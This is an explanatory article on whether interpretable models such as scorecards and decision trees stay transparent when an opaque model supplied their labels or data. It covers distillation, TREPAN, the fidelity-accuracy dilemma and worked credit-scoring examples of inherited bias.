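# Does an interpretable model stay transparent when an opaque model shaped its training data?

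## What is a transparent model, and how can an opaque one shape it?

An interpretable model is a predictive model that turns inputs into outputs by a rule a person can read and apply in full. Banks use such models to predict whether a borrower will default, and doctors use them to predict whether a patient will fall ill. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) defines the opposite, an opaque model or black box, as one that nobody can follow, because it is too complicated or because its owner keeps it secret. Developers often use opaque models to produce or prepare the data from which an interpretable model learns. A person can then follow every step of the interpretable model without knowing that an opaque model helped shape it.

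Suppose a lender scores loan applicants with a neural network. The network passes each application through layers of weighted sums, and nobody on the staff can explain why one applicant scored 640 and another 710. When the regulator asks for reasons, the lender runs its past applicants through the network, fits a ten-line scorecard to the resulting scores, and replaces the network with the scorecard. A loan officer can now calculate any applicant's score by hand. But the scorecard's points were fitted to the network's scores, so records of who repaid influenced them only through the network.

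This lender is invented, but FICO, an American credit-scoring company, recommends the procedure in its post *Combining Machine Learning with Credit Risk Scorecards* to businesses that hesitate to use machine learning directly. There may be many such businesses. As of November 2024, 54.12% of European banks used AI to score credit, according to European Banking Authority figures in *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025).

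### Models that people can read

A scorecard gives points for facts about a person and adds them up. In *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, Chi and Birbil (2026) built one from public data on 150,000 borrowers. It predicts whether a borrower will fall at least 90 days behind on a debt within two years.

| Fact about the borrower | Points |
|---|---|
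| Aged 52 or over | −2 |
| Share of revolving credit in use (one decimal, at most 1.5) | 10 × the share |
| Eight or more open credit lines and loans | +1 |
| At least one real estate loan | −1 |
| Any previous delinquency | +9 |

A borrower aged 40 who uses 40% of the available credit, has nine open accounts and a mortgage, and once paid a bill more than a month late scores 0 + 4 + 1 − 1 + 9 = 13 points. A second table lists a risk of 14.0% for totals between 10 and 14. Without the late payment, the total is 4 and the risk is 2.8%. Chi and Birbil fitted this card directly to what borrowers did, without an opaque model, but the invented lender's card could look exactly the same.

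A scorecard is a type of additive model, which has the form f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ). Each f is a curve that depends on a single input, so a person can plot each curve and see what that input contributes. In a scorecard, most of the curves are step functions. In *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores*, Georgantas and Richiardi (2026) give the example of a score for the risk of being hospitalized with heart failure. Smoking adds 1.1 points on a logarithmic scale, which multiplies the risk by about three (e^1.1 ≈ 3). They warn against reading the points as causal effects. The points the model adds for smoking may differ from smoking's actual effect on the heart.

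A decision tree makes a prediction through a series of tests rather than a sum. The first test might be whether the borrower has ever been delinquent and, if so, the next might be whether more than half the credit is in use. Each path ends at a leaf that holds the prediction. A rule list is a sequence of if-then statements, and the first one that fits the borrower determines the prediction. Both handle interactions well, meaning situations where one fact matters only in combination with another. Rudin and colleagues recommend them for categorical data with complex interactions, and note that scoring systems can be small enough to memorise.

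A model's transparency depends largely on its size. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, call simplicity a widely used proxy for transparency. It is only a proxy, and using a tree does not guarantee it, since a tree can have 5,000 leaves. Fahner (2025), in *Creating Palatable Local Score Explanations for Tree Segmented Generalized Additive Models*, warns that once a model has more than a handful of features, a detailed account of what each one contributed could overwhelm less technical readers. Ensembles, which combine the outputs of many trees, can be much larger. One of FICO's can have thousands of trees and tens of thousands of parameters. As *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) points out, a lender using such a model has no table of coefficients to give a regulator.

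### Teachers and students

In the lender's case, the network is the teacher, the model whose outputs are used for training, and the scorecard is the student. Training a student to reproduce a teacher's outputs is called distillation. *Residual-as-Teacher* (Yamamoto and Wainwright, 2026) traces the idea to the 1990s, when Breiman and Shang used a single decision tree to approximate a whole ensemble. A teacher can supply hard labels, which are the classes it picks ("default" or "no default"), or soft labels, which are the probabilities or scores behind the choice. Two borrowers with default probabilities of 0.51 and 0.97 get the same hard label but different soft labels. Yamamoto and Wainwright report that soft labels generally produce better students.

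Two measures of a student's success are easy to confuse. Fidelity is how closely its outputs match the teacher's on a stated set of cases. Accuracy is how closely they match what happened in the world. Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, writes them as a pair of formulas, which in plain notation come to:

- fidelity = 1 − average error of the student against the teacher
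- accuracy = 1 − average error of the student against the truth

Suppose the network predicts "default" or "no default" correctly for 80 borrowers out of 100, and the card agrees with the network on 95. The card's fidelity is 95%, but its accuracy could be anywhere from 75% to 85%, depending on how many of the five disagreements it gets right. Which measure matters more depends on whether the student is a surrogate, which explains a teacher that still makes the decisions, or a replacement like the lender's card.

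### Five ways into the training data

An opaque model can shape the training data by supplying labels, generating records, filling in missing values, creating features or selecting cases. A single project may involve several of these.

FICO's account of a home equity portfolio shows why a lender might want a teacher's labels. A conventional scorecard builder divides each input into ranges, or bins, and computes a "weight of evidence" for each, which is the logarithm of the bin's share of all good borrowers divided by its share of all bad ones. If a bin holds 10% of the good and 20% of the bad, its weight of evidence is ln(0.5), or about −0.69. Only 0.2% of borrowers in this portfolio had defaulted, so a sample of 10,000 would contain 20 defaulters across all the bins, and one default more or less could change a bin's points substantially. FICO instead trained a tree ensemble and used its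 scores in each bin to estimate the weight of evidence. FICO reports that the resulting scorecards predicted almost as well as the ensemble, and that a neural network would have worked equally well as the teacher. This is a sensible answer to scarce data, but it makes the points depend on the teacher in the bins where actual defaults were too few to check them.

In another post, FICO describes "transmuting" an algorithmic model into a scorecard while imposing legal and operational constraints on the weights. Rule sets can also be derived from an opaque model. *NeuroRule* (2026) uses an evolutionary search to generate candidate rule sets and scores each one against a neural network's predictions instead of the original labels.

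The Spanish bank BBVA tried the method on Mexican mortgages. In *Towards Global Explanations for Credit Risk Scoring*, Unceta, Nin and Pujol (2018) trained an opaque ensemble on loan records, had it label a million randomly generated applicants, and fitted a decision tree to the result. On real test loans, the ensemble was right 79% of the time and the tree about 74%. The paper presents the tree as a good copy, but 1,025 of the 1,328 borrowers had repaid, so predicting repayment for everyone would have been right about 77% of the time. Accuracy is a crude measure when defaults are the minority, and the tree may have caught some defaults that this constant prediction would miss. Even so, the figures give little reason to think that much predictive skill passed from the ensemble to the tree.

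**Records.** BBVA's artificial applicants were drawn at random, and only their labels came from an opaque model. In other projects, a learning procedure shapes the records as well. *Class-Imbalanced-Aware Adaptive Dataset Distillation for Scalable Pretrained Model on Credit Scoring* (2025) condenses credit data, rather than a model, into a much smaller synthetic set tuned to preserve the pattern of the rarer class. Restrictions on sharing private data are one motive for doing this. A scorecard fitted to such a set would be based on synthetic borrowers.

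**Gaps.** Applicants leave blanks on their forms. Chi and Birbil filled the blanks in their data with the column's median, a rule that anyone can state in a sentence and dispute. Suppose the invented lender instead has a neural network estimate each missing income from the applicant's postcode, job and spending. This is called imputation. The completed column looks the same either way, but "income" on the scorecard now means reported income for some people and the network's estimate for others.

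**Features.** A network might reduce two years of bank transactions to a number that the lender names "spending stability", which then takes up one line of the card. The line is easy to read, but it is hard to tell what the number measures. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* describes a milder version. An opaque model trains on all the available features, explanation tools rank them by importance to that model, and an interpretable model then trains on the top-ranked ones. The features keep their ordinary meaning, and the opaque model influences which ones are selected.

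**Cases.** An opaque model can also decide which cases enter the data. *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (Creel, 2020) gives the example of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, where sorting algorithms keep about 100 of every 600 million collisions. Physicists were considering deep learning for the job. If they had used it, no one could have reconstructed why it kept one collision and discarded another. In lending, every borrower in BBVA's data had already passed the bank's credit check, so the data didn't show how rejected applicants would have behaved. If an opaque model had made those approvals, it would have determined which borrowers appeared in every later data set, even if the model trained on that data was simple.

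### What existing definitions cover

The best-known analysis of transparency, Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), distinguishes three kinds. A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning procedure. For linear models, for example, one can prove that training will converge on a unique solution. Lipton argues that no type of model is interpretable by nature, since even a list of rules can be too long for anyone to follow. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses these three kinds to sort its candidate models.

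The lender's card does well on all three. A clerk can compute it, its lines have plain meanings, and the procedure that fitted it can be as well understood as any in statistics, because fitting it to a network's scores uses the same mathematics as fitting it to repayments. None of the three depends on where the training data came from. Decomposability comes closest, since Lipton requires the inputs themselves to be interpretable, which excludes models with heavily engineered or anonymous features. That requirement would exclude "spending stability", but it would allow labels from a network, and also imputed incomes as long as the column had a sensible name.

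Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm a system carries out, and structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries it out. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the data. Creel's example is the scores that American courts use to predict reoffending, which often count prior arrests. If police arrest members of one racial group more often for the same conduct, the scores reflect that skew. Nobody can find the skew by studying the algorithm or the code, so Creel concludes that one has to know how the data were collected.

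So run transparency extends to training data, and it could also apply to the lender's card. But it would have to cover four runs: the one that scores today's applicant, the one that fitted the card, the one in which the network scored the old applicants, and the one that trained the network. Creel also sets aside opacity that arises because a company conceals information, which is what happens when a lender never mentions its retired network. Even a complete record of all four runs would not establish whether the network's scores were any good.

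### Three properties to keep apart

Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, observes that people use "transparency" sometimes for a property of a system and sometimes for what humans are in a position to know about it. The distinction matters for the lender's card, which can be perfectly legible while the people who rely on it know very little about how it was made. Three questions about the card have separate answers.

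The card has a *readable function* if a person can see what it computes. One look settles this.

A model has a *traceable origin* if a person can find out which data and which other models shaped it. For the card, this requires separate records showing that a network supplied the scores, which version was used, what data trained it, and who filled in the missing incomes. A lender that publishes the card but not these records could be accused of using the card to hide the network's assumptions.

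It has *independent support* if there is evidence for it that does not come from the network. The obvious source is outcome data, meaning records of what happened, made without the network. The lender could wait two years and compare the card's predictions with actual repayments. FICO reports checking its scorecards on a later period, which counts as independent support insofar as the check compared the scores with actual defaults. But if the network decided who got loans, repayment records exist only for people it approved, so they cannot show whether the card is right about the people it rejected.

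Any of these properties can occur without the others. A lender might fully document its network but never check the card against actual repayments. A card whose history is lost might still predict defaults well for a decade, and so might a neural network that no one can read. Rudin and colleagues write that interpretable models "permit a decision of trust, rather than trust itself". A reader of the lender's card can see that a past delinquency subtracts nine points. To judge whether nine is right, the reader also needs to know where the number came from and how borrowers with a past delinquency have repaid.

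## Is the simple model meant to explain the opaque one or to replace it?

The lender's scorecard is a replacement, but if the network had stayed in use, the same scorecard could have served as a surrogate. It can't be ideal for both purposes, because a surrogate should reproduce the network's mistakes, which a replacement should avoid. Researchers in rule extraction, who derive readable rules from trained networks, worked for about fifteen years before anyone stated this conflict explicitly.

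### Rules that copy a network exactly

Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, traces the field to Gallant, who in 1988 described expert systems that used a neural network as their store of knowledge. To explain such a system's conclusions, Gallant wrote a routine that turned a simple network into if-then rules.

Craven and Shavlik, in *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining*, give a toy example with five yes-or-no inputs, x₁ to x₅. The network adds 6 if x₁ is true, 4 if x₂ is true and 4 if x₃ is true. It subtracts 4 if x₅ is true and ignores x₄. If the total exceeds 9, the output is "yes". Three rules list every way to get there:

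- x₁, x₂ and x₃ are true
- x₁ and x₂ are true, and x₅ is false
- x₁ and x₃ are true, and x₅ is false

The second rule works because x₁ and x₂ already contribute 10, and neither x₃ nor x₄ can lower the total. Together the rules match the network on all 32 possible inputs. The lender would therefore make the same decisions whether it used the rules to explain the network or to replace it.

Researchers can rarely extract an exact set of rules from a larger network. A rule can require an input to be true, require it to be false or leave it out, so n inputs allow 3ⁿ possible rules. That is 243 rules for five inputs and about 3.5 billion for twenty. Even where an exact set of rules exists, it may be too long for anyone to read. Researchers therefore settled for approximations. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviewed 89 papers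 and found that work on these methods boomed in the 1990s, then declined and has recently revived. Most of the methods suit networks with few layers.

### Three kinds of method and four criteria

*Survey and Critique of Techniques for Extracting Rules from Trained Artificial Neural Networks* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) sorts the early methods by how much they use the network's internal structure.

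A decompositional method writes rules for each unit of the network and combines them. In another of Craven and Shavlik's examples, the output is "yes" if any of three hidden units is on, and the first hidden unit is on if x₁ and x₂ are true. Substituting one rule into the other gives "yes if x₁ and x₂ are true". These methods usually assume that every hidden unit is either on or off, which is only roughly true of most networks.

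A pedagogical method ignores the network's units and uses only its inputs and outputs. An eclectic method examines the units, but its rules relate inputs directly to outputs. The categories are not entirely distinct. In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, Thrun tests a candidate rule by calculating the range of values each unit could take if the rule's conditions held. Zhou classifies this method as pedagogical, although the calculation passes through every layer.

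Pedagogical methods matter most for readable models with opaque teachers because they amount to distillation. They use the teacher's answers to make training data for the readable model. Since they need only those answers, they work even when the owner keeps the teacher's inner workings secret.

Andrews, Diederich and Tickle also proposed four criteria for judging the extracted rules: fidelity, accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility. Consistency means that rules extracted after different training runs classify the same cases alike. Comprehensibility depends on the number of rules and the number of conditions in each. Their stated motive was explanation, because they feared that networks would never reach their full potential without it. But their criteria fit both purposes, since fidelity tests the rules as an explanation of the network and accuracy tests them as a substitute for it.

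### TREPAN

The best-known pedagogical method is TREPAN, short for "trees parroting networks". Craven and Shavlik introduced it in the mid-1990s in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. It grows a decision tree from a network's answers in five steps.

1. The network classifies every training case, and its answer replaces the recorded one. If a hospital's records list a patient as healthy and the network outputs "diseased", the tree learns "diseased". In the thesis that describes the method in full, Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, writes that "we treat the network's classifications as ground truth".
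2. TREPAN makes up additional cases. An ordinary tree builder runs short of data as it works downwards, because each test divides the remaining cases. TREPAN tops them up by drawing a value for each feature from that feature's marginal distribution, meaning how often each value occurs in the training data regardless of the other features. The made-up case has to satisfy the tests higher up the tree, and the network then labels it.
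3. The algorithm chooses a test. It begins with the single condition that best separates the classes, then tries adding others to form an "m-of-n" test, such as "at least two of these three conditions hold". One such test can replace a whole branch of ordinary ones.
4. It decides where to grow next by multiplying the share of cases that reach a leaf by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree. A leaf that 40% of cases reach with 5% disagreement scores 0.02. A leaf that 10% reach with 30% disagreement scores 0.03, so it goes first.
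5. A branch stops growing once enough queries show, with 95% confidence, that the network gives at least 95% of the cases there the same answer. In the experiments, the whole tree stopped at 15 tests.

Every step is meant to make the tree faithful to the network, and the recorded outcomes are not used once the network is trained. Craven and Shavlik still compared the accuracy of their trees with that of trees grown from the original data by C4.5, a standard algorithm.

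| Task | Network's accuracy | C4.5 tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (DNA regions that start gene activity) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

In the heart disease test, a tree trained on the network's predicted diagnoses was almost 11 points more accurate than a tree trained on the patients' actual diagnoses. It was also smaller, with about 12 tests on average against 17 or 18. The network had found a pattern that C4.5 missed in some 270 training cases, and it could then label as many further cases as were needed to build the tree.

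The data-mining article reports a gap of 8.6 points on heart disease with a later version of TREPAN. On promoters, the TREPAN tree was only 2.4 points better than the C4.5 tree and much harder to read, since its tests referred to features about 105 times, compared with 7 for the C4.5 tree. Craven and Shavlik also say they chose tasks on which networks beat ordinary trees. The results therefore show that a copied tree can keep much of a network's advantage where there is one, but not that copying a network is generally better than learning from data.

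Copying a network's mistakes raises a tree's agreement with the network but lowers its accuracy. The heart disease and promoter tasks have only two possible answers, so whenever the tree and the network disagree, exactly one of them is right. We can therefore calculate how many of the network's mistakes the tree repeated from their error rates and how often they disagreed. The heart disease tree disagreed with its network on 5.9% of patients and was 2.7 points less accurate, so it must have been right on about 1.6% of patients where the network was wrong, and wrong on about 4.3% where the network was right. Since the network was wrong on 15.5% of patients, the tree repeated roughly nine in ten of its mistakes.

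On promoters, the same calculation shows that the tree corrected about six in ten of the network's mistakes and made new ones on almost 9% of cases. A biologist who used the tree to find out where the network goes wrong would mostly see correct answers in those places. The corrections make the tree a better replacement, though it is still three percentage points less accurate than the network overall.

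### What the made-up cases assume

TREPAN used at least 1,000 cases to choose each test in its tree. The heart disease data contain 303 patients, and Craven and Shavlik held back a tenth of them for evaluation in each round, so the algorithm had to generate more than 700 of the 1,000 cases it used to choose even the first test. At a branch that 20 real patients reached, it generated 980. The tree therefore depends a good deal on how the algorithm generates patients.

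Drawing each feature separately treats the features as unrelated. In a lender's data, this could produce a 20-year-old applicant with 30 years in the same job. The network's training data included no such person and didn't determine what the network should output for one, but the tree learns from that output as it does from any other. Craven acknowledges the problem and offers a partial remedy. Further down the tree, TREPAN can re-estimate the distributions from only the training cases that reach that point. If an earlier test has separated out the young applicants, their made-up job histories will be short. But this captures only relationships with features that the tree has already tested. Re-estimating also relies on fewer real cases, so TREPAN does it only when a statistical test finds that the distributions differ.

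The method also assumes that the training data have the right proportions. If 3% of past applicants were self-employed, about 3% of the invented ones will be, and little of the tree's limited size will be used for them. Craven considered spreading the invented cases evenly over all possible inputs, which would suit someone who wanted equal fidelity everywhere. But a small tree can't match a network everywhere, and Craven preferred to match it where real cases are likely. A third option, which avoids inventing cases, is to have the network label real cases whose outcomes nobody has recorded. Craven suggests this for DNA, where uncharacterised sequences are plentiful.

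How much these assumptions matter depends on what the tree is for. If it is meant to explain the network, the network's prediction for an improbable applicant is correct by definition, even if it is unreasonable, because the tree only has to show what the network would do. If the tree will be used to decide on loans, the same prediction is a guess that no repayment record can confirm or refute, because the applicant doesn't exist.

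### Zhou's dilemma

Like Craven and Shavlik, most researchers reported fidelity and accuracy side by side and tried to raise both. Zhou argued that this is often impossible. Fidelity is the share of test cases on which the rules give the network's answer, and accuracy is the share on which they give the true answer. When the network gets a case wrong, the rules lose accuracy if they give the network's answer and lose fidelity if they give the true one. Zhou calls this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma. It had come up in Zhou's earlier work, where one setting of an extraction algorithm produced rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy, and another setting did the reverse. The paper that presented the algorithm did not recommend either setting over the other.

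A simple model with perfect fidelity agrees with the network on every test case, so it has the same accuracy as the network. Suppose the lender's network is correct on 80 of 100 borrowers, and a card agrees with it on 93. If the card is correct on five of the seven disagreements and the network on the other two, the card is correct on 83 borrowers. Forcing it to agree with the network on all seven would lower that to 80, while a card that started at 76 would rise to 80. Zhou notes that many researchers had found their extracted rules to be more accurate than the network, and perfect fidelity would have made those rules less accurate.

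Zhou argued that the field had mixed up two goals. Rule extraction "for" neural networks is meant to explain how a trained network behaves. Fidelity to the network is therefore essential, and Zhou proposed dropping accuracy from the four criteria. Rules that outperform the network are even unwelcome, because they can't show how it actually works. Rule extraction "using" neural networks is meant to produce an accurate and readable model, and the network is just a tool for getting one. For this goal, Zhou proposed dropping fidelity instead.

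The distinction between "for" and "using" matches the one between surrogate and replacement, and much of the earlier work fits on one side of it. Gallant's routine was "for" a network. Breiman and Shang's born-again trees belong under "using". In 1996 they used an ensemble of trees to create a data set and grew a single tree from it, intending that tree to replace the ensemble with about the same accuracy. *Predicting the Benefit of Rule Extraction* also belongs under "using", because it defines the technique as converting an accurate opaque model into a transparent one. It reports that a few characteristics of a data set can predict whether the result will be accurate. TREPAN is harder to place because its algorithm is designed for fidelity, while much of the case for it rests on accuracy.

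Zhou goes slightly too far in calling fidelity useless for building a replacement. Fidelity is the wrong final test, but it may be the only available training target. For an invented case, or a real one with an unknown outcome, the true label h(x) is missing and the opaque model's output N(x) is the best substitute. Bewley allows for this when restating the dilemma for later methods: the opaque model can supply extra data and soft labels until the readable model is good enough to do without it. However, Bewley agrees with Zhou that there is no coherent halfway point between explaining the opaque model and replacing it.

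Bewley is mainly concerned with agents, meaning systems that take a series of actions, such as driving a car. The dilemma is worse for agents because small errors can build up. A driving model that copies its teacher almost perfectly may steer slightly differently once, reach a position the teacher would never have been in, and then go further astray. Fidelity therefore depends on whether it is measured in situations the teacher gets into or the student does. In one of Bewley's experiments, the largest trees matched the driving policies on more than 99.9% of unseen test cases, yet medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. Bewley also cites a tree that Coppens and colleagues trained to copy an agent playing a Mario game. Its score levelled off about 30% below the agent's, and roughly doubling the tree's size didn't help.

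### Leaving out the teacher's mistakes

One way to keep a replacement from repeating the teacher's mistakes is to leave them out of its training data. Li, Fan and colleagues tried this in *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate Circuit* (November 2026). They converted two small language models, layer by layer, into circuits of yes-or-no conditions joined by "and", "or" and "not". One task was to sort tweets into four classes of emotion. The first teacher, DistilGPT2, misclassified 225 of its 3,257 training tweets, or 6.9%. They fitted the circuit once to all the tweets with the teacher's labels, and once to only the 3,032 that the teacher got right.

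They did this for two types of circuit. One selects the words to take into account by comparing whole-number scores, and the other by applying learned rules.

| How the circuit selects words | Fitted on | Accuracy | Agreement with the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| By scores | All tweets | 66.4% | 72.0% |
| By scores | Tweets the teacher got right | 68.3% | 71.0% |
| By rules | All tweets | 52.4% | 56.9% |
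| By rules | Tweets the teacher got right | 54.8% | 56.4% |

Leaving out the teacher's mistakes raised accuracy by about two points and lowered agreement by one point or less, as one would expect from Zhou's argument. But the evidence is weak because each row comes from a single run. Across repeated runs, the filtered circuits had a standard deviation of 0.8 points for scores and 1.4 for rules. The comparison can also be noisy when few tweets are removed. With the second teacher, a shortened version of the language model BERT, leaving out the only ten training tweets it got wrong shifted the rule-based circuit's accuracy by 5.4 points.

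The filter is also weaker than it looks. DistilGPT2 was wrong on 6.9% of the tweets it had trained on but on 25.3% of new ones. The tendencies that cause the errors on new tweets probably still affect its answers on the 3,032 tweets that remain, where they happen to produce the right answer. And because the filter needs a correct label for every tweet, it can't screen invented cases.

Li and colleagues present their circuits both as replacements that run in place of the teacher network and as a block-by-block account of it. The first description fits better. Averaged over five runs, the score-based circuit classified 67.7% of test tweets correctly, compared with 74.7% for the teacher and 64.0% for a simple model that adds up word weights. It agreed with the teacher on 71% of tweets. A reader can follow exactly how the circuit classified a tweet, but for the other 29% this explains an answer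 the teacher didn't give.

### A tree that takes over from a language model

In October 2026, Ceder, Freitag and Åkesson set out in *Teaching a Tree to Recover* to replace an opaque model with a simple one, which they corrected using evidence from outside the opaque model. In their simulation, a warehouse robot freezes when it meets an obstacle missing from its map. A supervisor then has to choose whether to plan a new route, wait, call a human or do something else. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, can make the choice, but it takes about a second and a half each time. Ceder and colleagues had it teach a decision tree. Every two seconds, the tree searches for a reliable rule that fits the robot's situation. If it finds none, the language model answers, and that answer becomes a new rule. The tree may use the rule by itself once the model has confirmed it in a second episode.

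One of the first rules was to wait whenever a moving pedestrian blocked the route. After each episode, the system re-ran the simulation, leaving out one of the robot's interventions each time, to see what difference each had made. These replays showed that ten waits were unnecessary or harmful and none were needed, although waiting had seemed to work because the pedestrian usually walked on and the robot got going again. The system therefore retired the rule at the sixth episode in all three training runs. Trees trained without the replays kept the rule, waited about 500 times per run, and failed in layouts where the obstacle never moved and the robot should have called for help.

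In 20 new layouts where the robot always failed without a supervisor, the finished trees handled 18.3 on average with no language model running, while the language model itself handled 16.3. The replays can't explain this lead, because the trees trained without them handled 18. Speed is a more likely reason: the language model's decisions took effect about eight control cycles after the situation they responded to, and the tree's after one. The replays did help on other layouts. Over the 200 training layouts, the full method succeeded in 198 on average and plain distillation in 192. On another 100 new layouts, the trees from the full method succeeded in 96, 92 and 96, and those from plain distillation in 92 every time.

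When the robot drove the same layouts repeatedly, replays removed the waiting rule from the student in eight of nine runs, but in two runs the teacher, a language model, reintroduced it on the next visit. Removing an assumption from the student does not remove it from the teacher, so a student that keeps learning needs continual checks.

Few replacement models can be checked in these ways. Ceder and colleagues could re-run an episode because a simulator controlled everything in it, and they leave open whether the method would work as well on a real robot. A lender that refused a loan can't go back and grant it to see whether the applicant would have repaid.

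### What each role requires

Suppose the lender's network underrates people who have recently moved house. If the network stays in use, the card that explains it must take points off for moving. A regulator looking for the fault can read only the card, and a card without the penalty would make the network look fairer than it is. The right test for this card is its fidelity to the network on the kinds of applicants the regulator cares about, not how well it predicts repayments.

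If the card is to make the decisions, it should not include the penalty. Fitting the card to the network's scores will tend to reproduce the penalty, and copying this fault will raise the card's fidelity. The lender has to judge this card by repayments, and needs enough repayment data from recent movers to justify departing from the network's scores.

The card's role can also change after it is built. A bank might commission a tree to explain its network, find that the staff like it, and let it replace the network. The tree was right to copy the network's mistakes when it was meant to explain them, but it would now be making those mistakes about customers. Before switching, the bank would have to retest the tree against outcomes instead of the network's predictions. That may be difficult in the same situations that make a teacher attractive. Where defaults are as rare as in FICO's home equity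 portfolio, a sample might contain only one or two defaulters who had moved recently.

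## What does a simple model inherit from labels an opaque model supplied?

A scorecard fitted to a network's scores can inherit the network's faults, such as the penalty for moving house. The scorecard's inputs determine how much of a fault it inherits and on which line the fault appears. For the simplest scorecards, a short calculation gives both.

### The truth plus the teacher's error

Write the teacher's score for a case x as t(x) = f(x) + b(x). Here f(x) is the true expected outcome, such as the average loss on borrowers like x, and b(x) is the teacher's systematic error for such borrowers. Fitting a student by least squares means choosing, from all the functions the student can express, the one with the smallest average squared distance from t. If the student is a weighted sum of fixed inputs, this is a projection, like dropping a perpendicular from a point onto a plane. The projection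 of a sum is the sum of the projections, so

student = P(t) = P(f) + P(b)

The first term is the best this type of student could do if fitted to the truth. The second is the teacher's error, as far as the student can reproduce it from its inputs. A student fitted to a very large number of actual outcomes would contain only the first term, because random variation in outcomes averages out. More labels from the teacher don't shrink the second term, because the teacher makes the same error every time it scores the same case.

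A scorecard with fixed bins fits this description exactly, but a decision tree doesn't. The labels determine which tests the tree contains, so a teacher's error can change those tests as well as the numbers at the leaves. Similarly, on a scorecard limited to ten lines, an error may take up a line that a real pattern would have filled.

A student that can express everything the teacher computes will copy it exactly. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (Ojha, Li and colleagues, 2022) shows this for a linear teacher and a linear student. The teacher's scores on m + 1 suitably varied cases determine all its weights, where m is the number of inputs. For example, the scores of six such applicants would be enough to recover a secret linear formula with five inputs.

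Some systematic errors come from the type of teacher. Yamamoto and Wainwright note that tree-based methods tend to produce sudden jumps, smoothing methods blur them, and deep networks tend to produce functions that vary slowly. Suppose the risk of default jumps when debt payments pass 40% of income, and the lender's network turns the jump into a gentle slope. A scorecard with a bin boundary at 40% could represent the jump exactly, but if it is fitted to the network's scores, it will show a smaller step there and spurious differences among the bins on each side.

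### One false assumption, three scorecards

Suppose the true expected loss on a loan, in hundreds of euros, is 2·x₁, where x₁ is the number of payments the applicant has missed. The network computes 2·x₁ + z, where z is 1 for applicants who live in one particular postcode and 0 for everyone else. It therefore overestimates the loss by €100 for the 30% of applicants who live there. Another input, x₂, is 1 for applicants who rent their home and 0 for those who don't. Half of all applicants rent, and 50% of renters live in the postcode, compared with 10% of non-renters. Missed payments are independent of everything else.

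If the card includes both x₁ and z, least squares gives 2·x₁ + z, which matches all the network's scores exactly. Anyone who reads the card can see a charge of €100 for living in the postcode and ask the lender to justify it.

If the card includes x₁ and x₂ but not the postcode, renting becomes a proxy for the postcode. The average of z is 0.5 among renters and 0.1 among the rest, so the card becomes 0.1 + 2·x₁ + 0.4·x₂. If the card includes only x₁, the average error across all applicants becomes part of the constant, and the card becomes 0.3 + 2·x₁.

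The table shows how much each model overestimates the loss.

| Applicant | Share of applicants | Network, or card with postcode | Card with renting | Card with missed payments only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the postcode, rents | 25% | €100 | €50 | €30 |
| In the postcode, doesn't rent | 5% | €100 | €10 | €30 |
| Elsewhere, rents | 25% | €0 | €50 | €30 |
| Elsewhere, doesn't rent | 45% | €0 | €10 | €30 |

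The average is €30 in every column. Taking the postcode off the card spreads the network's mistake over other people without removing it. A quarter of applicants rent outside the postcode, and the second card overestimates their losses by €50 because of an error the network made about other applicants.

Spreading the error makes the card more accurate by the usual measure, average squared error, which is 0.30 for the network, 0.13 for the card with renting and 0.09 for the card with only missed payments. But it also makes the error harder to find, because extra points for renting look like an ordinary lending judgement and few readers would question the constant at the top of a card.

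If residents of the postcode also tended to miss more payments, the coefficient of x₁ would absorb part of the postcode error and rise above 2. This may be the hardest case to notice, because missed payments do predict losses and only the size of the coefficient would be wrong.

The choice of training cases can also change the card, even if the network and the list of inputs stay the same. Suppose the lender made up applicants for the network to score, drawing each feature separately, as TREPAN does at the top of its tree. Postcode and renting would be unrelated among these applicants, so renting would get no points and the constant would rise by 0.3 instead.

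### Why a teacher's labels can still help

A borrower with a 5% risk of default either defaults or doesn't, so the outcome is a noisy label for that risk. A teacher model's score can come much closer to it. Breiman and Shang had already observed, as Yamamoto and Wainwright point out, that a student trained on a teacher's outputs can outperform one trained on the original data, because the teacher removes noise from the labels.

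Suppose one bin of the scorecard holds 100 borrowers, each with a 5% risk of default. The default rate in the lender's repayment records for that bin will typically be off by about 2.2 percentage points (√(0.05 × 0.95 / 100)). If the network gives every borrower in the bin a risk of 6%, it is off by only one point, so its labels are the better guide. With 475 borrowers, the labels and the records are about equally accurate. With more than that, the records are better, because their error keeps shrinking while the network's stays at one point.

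Mixing the network's score with the observed rate can be more accurate than using either alone. For the bin of 100, a mixture of 83% score and 17% observed rate lowers the typical error to about 0.9 points. The card also inherits less of the network's error. With the same weights, its false coefficient for renting would fall from 0.4 to about 0.33.

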